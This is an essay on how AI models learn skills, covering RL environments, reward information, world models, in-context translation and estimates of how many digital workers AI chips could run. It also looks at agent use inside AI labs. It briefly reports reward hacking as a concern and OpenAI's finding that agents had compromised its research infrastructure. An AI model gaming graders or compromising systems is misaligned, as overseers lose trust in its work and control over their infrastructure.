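Spreadsheet work also needs a simulated workplace, which developers call a reinforcement learning environment. It contains a copy of the software, some files to work on, and a program that checks the result. Building one can mean copying whole websites, and SemiAnalysis reports that AI laboratories outsource much of this slow work. Dataconomy describes simulated software in which agents review legal contracts or patient records. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. They found that mathematics and coding came first, but that office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, is now a fast-growing use for these environments.

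The model then practises. In a common method called GRPO, it makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt i receives a reward r_i. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, give the calculation that follows:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one attempt out of 64 succeeds and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the success gets an A of about 7.9 and each failure gets −0.13.

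The figure of 64 comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which attributes it to the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Mechanize expects that one attempt at an office or programming task will soon use about 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts cost $480, and using the task in five training runs costs $2,400. Five runs would mean 320 attempts, which fits Patel's "hundreds", although the runs may involve several versions of the model. Mechanize uses the estimate to argue that developers should pay more for good tasks, so it has a reason to choose high numbers.

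The companies that recruit the experts have grown quickly. Mercor, one of the largest, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of general-purpose models. The figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained, summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or roughly $410 million in those six months. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would pay about 4,000 people to work full time.

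Investors expect more growth. Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November, its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that the company was seeking customers among Chinese developers. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic alone had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces.

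These sums are a poor measure of how slowly models learn. Developers also pay experts to test finished models, and they would pay to teach new skills even to a model that learned quickly, if each skill earned enough money.

### Less than one bit per attempt

Part of the reason for so much practice is that a right-or-wrong reward carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one result, measured in bits, is

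H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives at most 1 bit of information, when the probability of success p is 0.5. At p = 0.01 it gives about 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always a predictable failure. The model might write 500,000 tokens to get that 0.08 bits. Training on a 1,000-token lease written by a lawyer gives feedback on every token. If the model typically gave each correct token a probability of one quarter, the lease would provide 2,000 bits, though most would concern wording rather than law.

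Rare success is an even bigger problem when the method compares attempts within a group. If all 64 attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens 53% of the time when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 94% of the time when it succeeds once in a thousand. Developers therefore need expert examples to raise the success rate before practice can help much.

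Even twenty bits are enough to pick out one of a million ways of working, and pretraining may already have given the model the right one. In that case, practice only has to make the model more likely to use it. The low bit count is therefore a stronger argument against learning something wholly new by trial and error than against improving a skill the model partly has.

A rubric gives richer feedback. Ten yes-or-no items carry up to 10 bits, or at most about 3.5 if the developer adds them up into one score from 0 to 10. The score distinguishes a nearly acceptable lease from a hopeless one, so the model can learn even when no draft is good enough. A lawyer's comment that clause 7 contradicts clause 3 is more useful because it shows where the mistake is. An apprentice can act on the comment at once, but this kind of training reduces it to a number. Rubrics also give models more to exploit.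 Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the job, as a top concern.

### Practising inside a learned model of the world

An agent can also learn from everything that happens during an attempt, whatever the final score. If it predicts the result of each action, it gets feedback at every step. Once the predictions are good enough, it can practise on imagined situations without more real experience. Researchers call the part that makes these predictions a world model.

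Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap used this method to train Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). They had 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including every key press and mouse movement. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the next images from the previous ones and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate useful stretches of play and to predict rewards, and finally practised by trial and error inside its own predictions. It did not play the real game until the researchers tested it.

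Dreamer 4 was tested on finding a diamond in Minecraft, which requires a long chain of tools and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. It had an hour per game and received its intermediate goals in order. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. A vision-language model that was pretrained on far more data, and then learned from the same recordings by imitation, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. OpenAI's earlier agent learned from 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much as Dreamer 4, and rarely got beyond wooden sticks.

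The 2,541 hours of recordings equal more than five months of a person's waking hours, so Dreamer 4 still learns slowly by human standards. But it needed most of that time to learn how the game looks and behaves. When the researchers supplied the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of those hours, Dreamer 4 predicted the effects of actions 85 to 100% as well as when it had them for every hour, depending on the measure. Future agents might therefore learn mostly from ordinary video, which is plentiful.

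An agent can also learn a world model by playing. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the previous Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million steps of play, without any human recordings. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave their agent about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. The agent searched through possible futures in its learned model before each move, and repeatedly reviewed old experience using its latest knowledge. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, its average score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

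Scores for individual games varied widely around those averages. The agent beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11. In Breakout it scored about 14 times the human level, which pulls up the average. In Private Eye, where points are rare and a player has to explore, it scored 100 and the human scored 69,571. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, it scored zero. Two hours was enough when the game gave frequent feedback, but the agent did badly where a person's prior knowledge would suggest what to try.

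Language models don't generally train this way yet, partly because their developers have had easier options. A computer can run a program or check a calculation, so there is little need to train a model to predict the result. A world model for legal work would have to predict how clients, judges and opposing lawyers react, and nobody has built one accurate enough to train an agent in. An agent trained in an inaccurate one would learn to exploit its errors.

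Physical skills show how much more sample-efficient AI might become. Patel's essay notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. It estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if one counts the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience.

### Learning a language from one grammar book

In-context learning provides the best evidence against the claim that every skill needs hundreds of experts. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no text online, but a linguist has written a grammar of it. In a test called Machine Translation from One Book, a model receives the grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences in its prompt, and must translate new sentences.

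A linguist who did not speak Kalamang took the same test. The usual score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation overlaps with a correct one in short strings of letters. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that for English into Kalamang, the first models scored 45.8, the linguist 57.0, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 59.1. So one book was enough for a 2024 model to match a trained person on this measure.

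Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, say that models did worse than the person in the same experiments. The disagreement may come from the choice of measure, since Google's researchers also collected quality ratings. Neither measure is very reliable. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that the human translator, who was not fluent in Kalamang, also did the rating and could learn from the test sentences along the way. Each translation direction had only 50 test sentences, most of them short and easy.

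Aycock and colleagues also asked which part of the book helps. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its explanations and gave each part to a smaller Gemini model. Their metric, chrF++, also accounts for word order.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
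| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The translated example sentences make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all the benefit. The model translated into Kalamang better with the whole book than with the examples alone, but this advantage disappears after accounting for the extra test words in the whole book. A small translation program trained on the examples for an hour did about as well. The model therefore learned from translated sentences, as translation programs do, and made little use of the explanations of grammar.

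People may not learn much more from a grammar than language models do. Shaw and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and a linguist translate sentences with a dictionary and a 373-page grammar of Kanuri, which has millions of speakers in and around Nigeria but little text online. The linguist scored 19.3, and GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the full grammar and 19.2 with only the dictionary and the grammar's example sentences. Kanuri speakers and an English reader also rated the results against native speakers' translations, with 100% meaning equally good. The linguist got 12% for fluency and 27% for meaning, and GPT-4.1 with the example sentences got 15% and 29%. With one linguist and 102 sentences, these differences mean little, but both were clearly far below a native speaker.

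Newer models can follow a limited set of written rules. Petty and colleagues invented languages with made-up words, so that a model could translate only by applying the grammar in its prompt. GPT-5 was almost perfect with small grammars and short sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as grammars approached several thousand rules, about the size needed for a human language, and the model began to choose wrong words or invent new ones. The study didn't test people, who would also make mistakes with several thousand unfamiliar rules.

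Practice can also improve a model's ability to use reference material. Šnajdr and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 23,587 translation tasks, each with dictionary entries, example sentences and often passages from a grammar. They rewarded it for its chrF score, measured from 0 to 1. On five languages not in the training, its average rose from 0.18 to 0.27. A copy trained to imitate correct translations did better on the languages it had practised but fell to 0.09 on the new ones. Although a score of 0.27 still means a poor translation, the result suggests that developers can teach a model how to learn from a manual, so they would not have to hire experts for every manual.

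### Keeping what a session taught

A person who studies a grammar will remember some of it days later, but a model needs the book in its prompt again each time, and the Kanuri grammar takes up more than 300,000 tokens. Continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from its own work without losing older skills, remains unsolved in 2026. For example, lessons in some languages halved the imitation-trained Qwen model's score on others.

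Researchers have made progress with single documents. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a method that compresses a long text into a compact memory, which a model can load instead of the text. *SIEVE* (2026) goes further and trains written material into the weights from little data. Both include the Kalamang book in their tests. Teaching a model what a new employee learns in the first year is harder, because much of it comes from unrecorded conversations and mistakes. For now, most products rely on saved notes, summaries of earlier sessions and occasional retraining.

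### Ten cents a use

Slow learning may not matter much if a developer has to pay for it only once. Suppose a skill costs C dollars to teach, people use it N times before it goes out of date, and each use costs r dollars to run. Then

cost per use = C / N + r

If teaching a model a skill costs $10 million and the skill is used 100 million times, the teaching adds 10 cents to each use. At Mechanize's prices, running a 500,000-token task would cost $7.50, or 75 times as much. Epoch AI points out that running costs recur with every use, so they can't be spread across uses as the teaching cost can, though the price of a given level of ability falls quickly.

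The same calculation applies to people. If a course costs $5,000 and the employee uses the skill 1,000 times, the training adds $5 to each use. The model's training costs less per use once N passes two million. Later models may also learn the skill at lower cost through distillation. Patel thinks distillation explains why open models stay only months behind the leading models.

The reply is convincing for common work, but much work is rare. At the same price, teaching a skill that people use only 10,000 times would cost $1,000 per use. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of what developers have neglected. It matched 29 public AI benchmarks that models have not yet mastered to official lists of jobs, and found that the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. They reach 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among health care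 practitioners. Models can do many tasks that no benchmark covers, and Mercor profits from filling the gaps, so the 5% is better evidence of what developers have focused on than of what models can do.

Private work has a similar problem, since a company's procedures are of no use to anyone else and it may not want to share them. Foody says a company can start from a capable open model and train it on its own work for a fraction of what a leading laboratory spends. Mercor has told investors that start-ups and large companies will bring in more revenue than developers of general-purpose models by 2028. If that forecast is right, private skills will become cheaper to teach, but companies will still pay experts to teach them.

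Fast change reduces N. A skill that is used 100 million times a year and goes out of date every month would cost only about $1.20 a use to reteach. With 100,000 uses a year, it would cost about $1,200 a use. Developers can avoid most of this expense when the change fits in a prompt, as a new tax rate or a revised form does. They can't when the change involves unwritten knowledge, such as which of a firm's suppliers tend to deliver late and which manager will want to know.

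## Counting the digital workers that existing chips could run

Once a model has learned a skill, every copy of it has that skill, and a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI's chips could run about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks the AI can do. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

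The question came from an argument about economic growth. Companies can double the number of AI chips in a year, but the human workforce can't grow that fast. If AI could fully replace workers, the economy might grow many times faster. How soon that could happen depends partly on how many digital workers the chips can run.

### From chips to tokens

Denain and colleagues measured OpenAI's computing in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. They estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, to answer users' requests. The rest went to training and experiments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives an H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, so at full speed these chips could do

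480,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 8 × 10^25 operations a day

But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Denain and colleagues assumed that the chips run at 5 to 30% of full speed. That leaves about 10^25 operations a day.

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, but Denain and colleagues guessed that it uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing 10^25 operations a day by these numbers, and allowing for uncertainty about the chips, gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

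They also estimated the number of tokens per day from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at its recent growth rate it would have reached about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. They assumed that other companies' software, which calls the models directly, added another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion. The two approaches together gave a median of 19 trillion.

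Denain and colleagues thought this plausible because Google's models handled about 35 trillion tokens a day, but that figure very likely includes text the models only read. If the models read eight tokens for each one they generated, they generated about 4 trillion a day.

### From tokens to workers

Denain and colleagues converted the tokens into workers in two ways. First, they assumed that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that makes 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, and

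19 trillion / 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This treats a token of GPT-5's output as equal to a token of human thought. The second way uses tasks measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and records how long software tasks take people and whether AI can do them. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by these figures gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

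On these tasks, GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same time. The ratio could be below one for other work, such as translation, which Epoch AI says takes GPT-5 far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating. Denain and colleagues therefore combined both methods, which produced the median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

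The software tasks are the better guide of the two because they measure finished work, although in only one field. Nobody knows how much of a person's thinking is in words, or how much of it helps with the job.

### Dividing by the brain's computing

Other researchers have divided the available computing power by that of a human brain, without counting tokens. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, it does about 8.6 × 10^19 a day. OpenAI's 10^25 operations would then match about 116,000 brains, which Denain and colleagues round to 100,000.

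They describe this as about 500 times smaller than their own estimate, but their estimate of 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million. A summary of their article mentions "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the 500 may come from an earlier draft.

The brain calculation also includes all 24 hours of the day, while the token calculation includes only eight working hours. With eight hours in both, the brain calculation gives about 350,000 workers, and the difference shrinks to a factor of 20.

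The remaining difference comes mostly from how much computing each method attributes to a thought. At 10^15 operations a second and 240,000 tokens per working day, a brain does about 120 trillion operations per token, at least 200 times as many as GPT-5. The brain may do much more with each token, or most of its activity may go into seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. The 10^15 figure is also very uncertain.

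### The same calculation in December 2026

OpenAI now has far more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (range 1.25 to 2.19 million) at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing that year served users. Its computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. For 2026 it committed about $50 billion to computing, roughly triple the 2025 budget, so it is reasonable to assume that its computing power will grow by a factor of three to four over the year.

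| | October 2025 | December 2026 | Assumption for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips serving users (H100 equivalents) | 480,000 | 2.6–3.5 million | Half of a total that grew 3–4 times |
| Operations a day | 10^25 | 5–7 × 10^25 | Same share of full speed |
| Tokens a day | 19 trillion | 100–140 trillion | Same operations per token |
| Workers by speed of thought | 80 million | 430–580 million | 240,000 tokens a working day |
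| Workers by software tasks | 2.4–24 million | 13–170 million | 0.8–8 million tokens a working day |
| Combined median | 7 million | 40–50 million | Same weight for each method |

If the original interval grew in proportion, it would now be about 2 million to 2 billion. These figures describe the chips' capacity, not how much customers use them. The 20 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI's API handled in March 2026 included input as well as output.

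The assumption about operations per token could be badly wrong, since OpenAI's newer models may be much larger or smaller than GPT-5. Doubling the operations per token would halve the number of workers the chips could run.

The number of tokens per task has probably changed too. Examples that SemiAnalysis published from its own office suggest that eight hours of an analyst's work costs very roughly $7 to $30 with Claude Opus 4.7. At SemiAnalysis's estimated price of about $1 per million tokens, that is 7 to 30 million tokens. Its analysts' coding agents read about 300 tokens for every token they write, so an agent would write only 23,000 to 100,000 tokens in a day's work, fewer than a person thinks in the same time. Dividing OpenAI's tokens by that number would give a billion workers or more, but it would ignore the computing used for reading.

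### Why agents need more computing per written token

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5. The estimate accounts for reading input as well as generating output. The chips process a request's whole input together, at a speed limited by how fast they can calculate. They then generate the answer one token at a time, at a speed usually limited by how fast they can move data from memory.

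To generate each new token, the chips must load the model's weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 chips does this in 0.87 milliseconds, and each time they do, they can serve hundreds of users. The chips must also load a separate store of intermediate results for each user's input. This store is about 0.28 gigabytes for an input of 8,000 tokens and grows with the input's length, so an agent with a long history of files and earlier steps takes up much more of the rack's capacity than someone asking a short question.

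Epoch AI checked its calculation against 111 real tests and lowered its estimate for one rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The table gives the totals for all such chips sold by the end of 2025. I converted these totals to workers using the same range as before, 0.8 to 8 million tokens per worker per working day.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written a day | Digital workers |
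|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,700 trillion | 220 million–2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 520 trillion | 65–650 million |
| 128,000 | 43 trillion | 5–54 million |

The middle row is typical of requests from coding agents, but long sessions can easily exceed the last row. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing at the time, but the table assumes that all of them served users, with none left for training.

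Two other estimates are much lower. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its three methods starts from the $90 billion a year that customers were paying AI companies, so the estimate reflects demand as well as chip capacity. It also assumes that each worker generates 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens per second, which is closer to an agent-workday than to a day of finished work.

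In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, the 4 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024 could do 8 million hours of work every hour. Milkweed compares this with a billion knowledge workers, but chips run around the clock, so they would do the equivalent of 24 million eight-hour workdays every day.

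By the end of 2025, companies had 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents in use, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the total has since grown 2.6-fold and half of it serves models like GPT-5, Denain and colleagues' method gives roughly 250 million digital workers worldwide. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Whether AI produces more words than people

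In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day and all people on Earth about 100 trillion, according to Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* (2025). By those figures, people produced about a thousand times as many words as OpenAI.

Thompson (2026) estimates the human total in more detail. The estimate uses research on 2,197 people who spoke about 13,000 words a day on average, and adds 3,000 words for writing and typing. Multiplying these 16,000 words by 8.3 billion people and 1.33 tokens per word gives about 176 trillion tokens a day. This is probably somewhat high, because it includes babies and because many people write almost nothing on an ordinary day.

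In February 2026 Thompson projected that all AI models together would pass this total by June, and that a single company would do so by January 2027. Thompson started from about 60 trillion generated tokens a day at the end of 2025 and assumed tenfold growth each year. Many companies report only the tokens they process, which include text the model reads, so Thompson assumed that a quarter of those tokens were output.

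The result depends largely on that assumption. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the world's AI providers processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter in early 2026, or about 440 trillion a day. Growth of seven to ten times a year from late May would bring this to between 1,200 and 1,500 trillion a day by December. The number of generated tokens depends on the ratio of input to output tokens.

| Tokens read per token written | Generated per day, early 2026 | Generated per day, December 2026 |
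|---|---|---|
| 3 (Thompson) | 110 trillion | 310–370 trillion |
| 8 (typical earlier requests) | 49 trillion | 140–170 trillion |
| 25 (coding agents) | 17 trillion | 47–57 trillion |

With Thompson's ratio, AI passed the human total in about August 2026. With a ratio of 8 it is catching up now, and with a ratio of 25 it is far behind. The ratio is probably rising. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the share of tokens sent by agents rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), an agent may re-read its own work dozens or hundreds of times. So the claim that AI generates more words than people is plausible but not yet well supported.

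A comparison that counts what AI reads should also count what people hear and read. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that people take in 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 350 trillion tokens a day for the world's population. Adding the 176 trillion tokens that people say and write brings the total to about 530 trillion a day. AI companies probably passed that total around the middle of 2026.

Much of what models generate is also reasoning that no user reads. Thompson estimates that reasoning models use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per question as other models. The figure of 176 trillion for people leaves out thinking, so a fair comparison would either leave out the models' reasoning or include human thought.

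### Human thought

A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for 16 waking hours produces roughly 365,000 words of thought a day, or 490,000 tokens. The world's population therefore produces about 4,000 trillion tokens of thought a day, 23 times as much as people say and write. If AI now generates about 150 trillion tokens a day, that is less than 4% of the total for human thought.

The figure of 4,000 trillion is a rough guide, because people do not think in sentences all day. Much of what a carpenter or a chess player thinks may not be in words. But AI would remain well behind even if people thought in words for only a quarter of the day.

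Existing chips may be able to come closer to the human total than their current use suggests. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have generated 1,700 trillion tokens a day if they had only answered short requests. There is now 2.6 times as much computing, enough to generate about 4,400 trillion, slightly more than this estimate of all human thought. With long requests from agents, the chips would still generate only a small fraction of that estimate.

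### Why a worker count misleads

A count of digital workers depends heavily on which tokens are counted and how many make up a day's work. For example, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*). If each digital worker uses 240,000 tokens a day, that is about 14,000 workers. But if only one token in 300 is output, and a day's work takes 8 million output tokens, the same usage amounts to about one worker.

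The estimates also leave out the tasks that current models cannot do, and nearly every job includes some of them. If AI does 80% of a job and a person has to do the rest, extra copies of the AI soon have to wait for the person.

The estimates also don't measure quality outside the test tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A report that somebody must check and partly rewrite is worth less than a day's work, and the time spent checking it should be subtracted from the total.

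Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them are equivalent to far fewer than a million people for work that needs judgement or new ideas.

In some ways the count is conservative. If millions of copies could learn from their work and share what they learned, they would gain experience much faster than people do. Copies are also cheaper: an hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 in a software engineer's pay, while GPT-5 would do the same work for $1 to $10. *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers each use $600 of tokens a day. At those prices, $600 would pay for debugging that takes an engineer 8 to 75 working days.

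### When AI would pass each human total

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI reports that the capacity companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Computing alone understates the growth in work that agents can do, because newer chips also have faster memory and better connections. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing grew 2.6-fold. If capacity grows by a factor g each year, the time until AI passes a human total is

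years = ln(human total / AI total) / ln(g)

| Human total | AI total now | Passed at 2.6-fold growth | Passed at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and writing, 176 trillion tokens a day | 150 trillion | Early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| Thought, 4,000 trillion tokens a day | 150 trillion | Spring 2030 | Early 2029 |
| 1 billion knowledge workers | 250 million | Spring 2028 | Late 2027 |
| 3.5 billion workers of all kinds | 250 million | Autumn 2029 | Summer 2028 |

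The AI token totals assume eight tokens read per token written. A tenfold error in any starting figure would move its date by 2.4 years at the slower rate and 1.5 years at the faster one. The last two rows compare numbers only, since digital workers cannot do the physical work that much of the human workforce does.

Token use has recently grown faster than either rate, but that growth is slowing. Google's monthly total rose about fiftyfold in the year to April 2025, when it reached 480 trillion. It passed 1,300 trillion by October 2025, according to Google (2025), and Thompson lists 3,200 trillion for May 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the latest year. If the world's generated tokens kept growing sevenfold a year, they would pass human thought in the summer of 2028.

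Use cannot keep growing faster than capacity unless models need less computing power to run. Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as staff at Meta or Apple do, they would together need 10 to 350 trillion output tokens a day. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could supply 43 trillion a day for the longest requests. If demand exceeds supply, Epoch AI expects the largest models to rise in price and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

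Digital workers could matter in a small field even if they didn't outnumber the world's human workers. The leading AI companies together had only about 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers, when Denain and colleagues made their estimate. Seven million digital workers would outnumber those employees by about 700 to one. If the digital workers could do AI research well, they might speed up the development of better models, which could then allow the same chips to run more workers.

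## Agents and researchers inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories are a good place to see what extra digital labour achieves, because their staff use agents heavily and others can test whether the models they produce are better. OpenAI has published how much its research staff use agents, and Google DeepMind and outside evaluators at Anthropic have tried to measure whether AI makes models improve faster.

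### Three agent-workdays for every human one

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 hours for every hour people worked. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the agents' total includes subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its job.

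Some people use agents far more than others. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. In June, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) put the 99th percentile of daily users across the whole company at more than 60 agent-hours a day, spread over many agents at once. Heavy users probably account for much of the average of 3.1, so a typical researcher has fewer agents running than that.

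OpenAI measured its agents' running time, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work. Running time includes unproductive hours and leaves out the time people spend writing instructions and checking results. It can also understate the work, since an agent may finish in ten minutes what would take a person all day.

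OpenAI also has some evidence of results. In August, each active experimenter ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though available computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main technical help channels, and one support team stopped holding office hours. From January to July, agents' success rates generally rose for both shorter and longer tasks. An AI classifier judged success, and the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes.

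People still steer much of the work. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a very small share of what agents wrote, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a decision about what to study may take one paragraph and the code to test it thousands of lines. OpenAI also says that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It calls its current system a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

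### What faster agents do to a whole project

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents make 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 while the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. In general, if agents make a share p of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Making the agents another ten times faster would only shorten the project from 28 days to 20.8, and even infinitely fast agents could not get it below 20. Halving the other 20 days instead would shorten the project to 18 days.

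Those 20 days might go to choosing a direction, checking results or waiting for a training run to finish. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks computing power may become a more important limit. Safety problems can also delay research. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. While it tightened its controls, it paused reward-based training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

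The formula assumes that the parts of a project happen one after another and that the mix of work stays the same. But a researcher can plan one project while another's experiments run, and will probably do more of whatever work has become faster. Kwa (2026), an analysis for METR, allows for this. It starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But Kwa concludes, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

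Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The calculation assumes that new lines of code are as good and as concise as old ones, so if agents use more lines to do the same thing, the true gain is smaller. Researchers also share a limited supply of chips, so doubling what each of them could do might not double the company's progress.

### TasteVal: how much a researcher learns from each experiment

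Better judgement could shorten the wait for experiments. If 10 of the 20 slow days in the example went to experiments, and better choices halved that time, the project would take 23 days instead of 28. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models have this judgement by comparing 20 models with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

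The test has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing pretraining data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models cannot train on them, but they published a similar task that is not in the test. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text in all nine languages as well as possible.

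The researcher, either a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The researcher then designs the next experiment. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time and last up to 120 hours overall. Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so a model can reason at length between experiments.

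Jaffe and Sherburn measure efficiency by how much chip time a researcher needs to reach a given score. Since two attempts rarely end with the same score, they use the final score of the weaker one:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time

The weaker attempt counts as having used its whole budget. If the expert finishes lower after 40 hours and the model reached the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes lower and the expert reached the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 0.25. Each model attempted each task six times. The averages are geometric, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average out to 1.

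Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between tasks. At least two experts attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, whereas the model's figure averages all its attempts, so the model's lead over a typical expert would be larger. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

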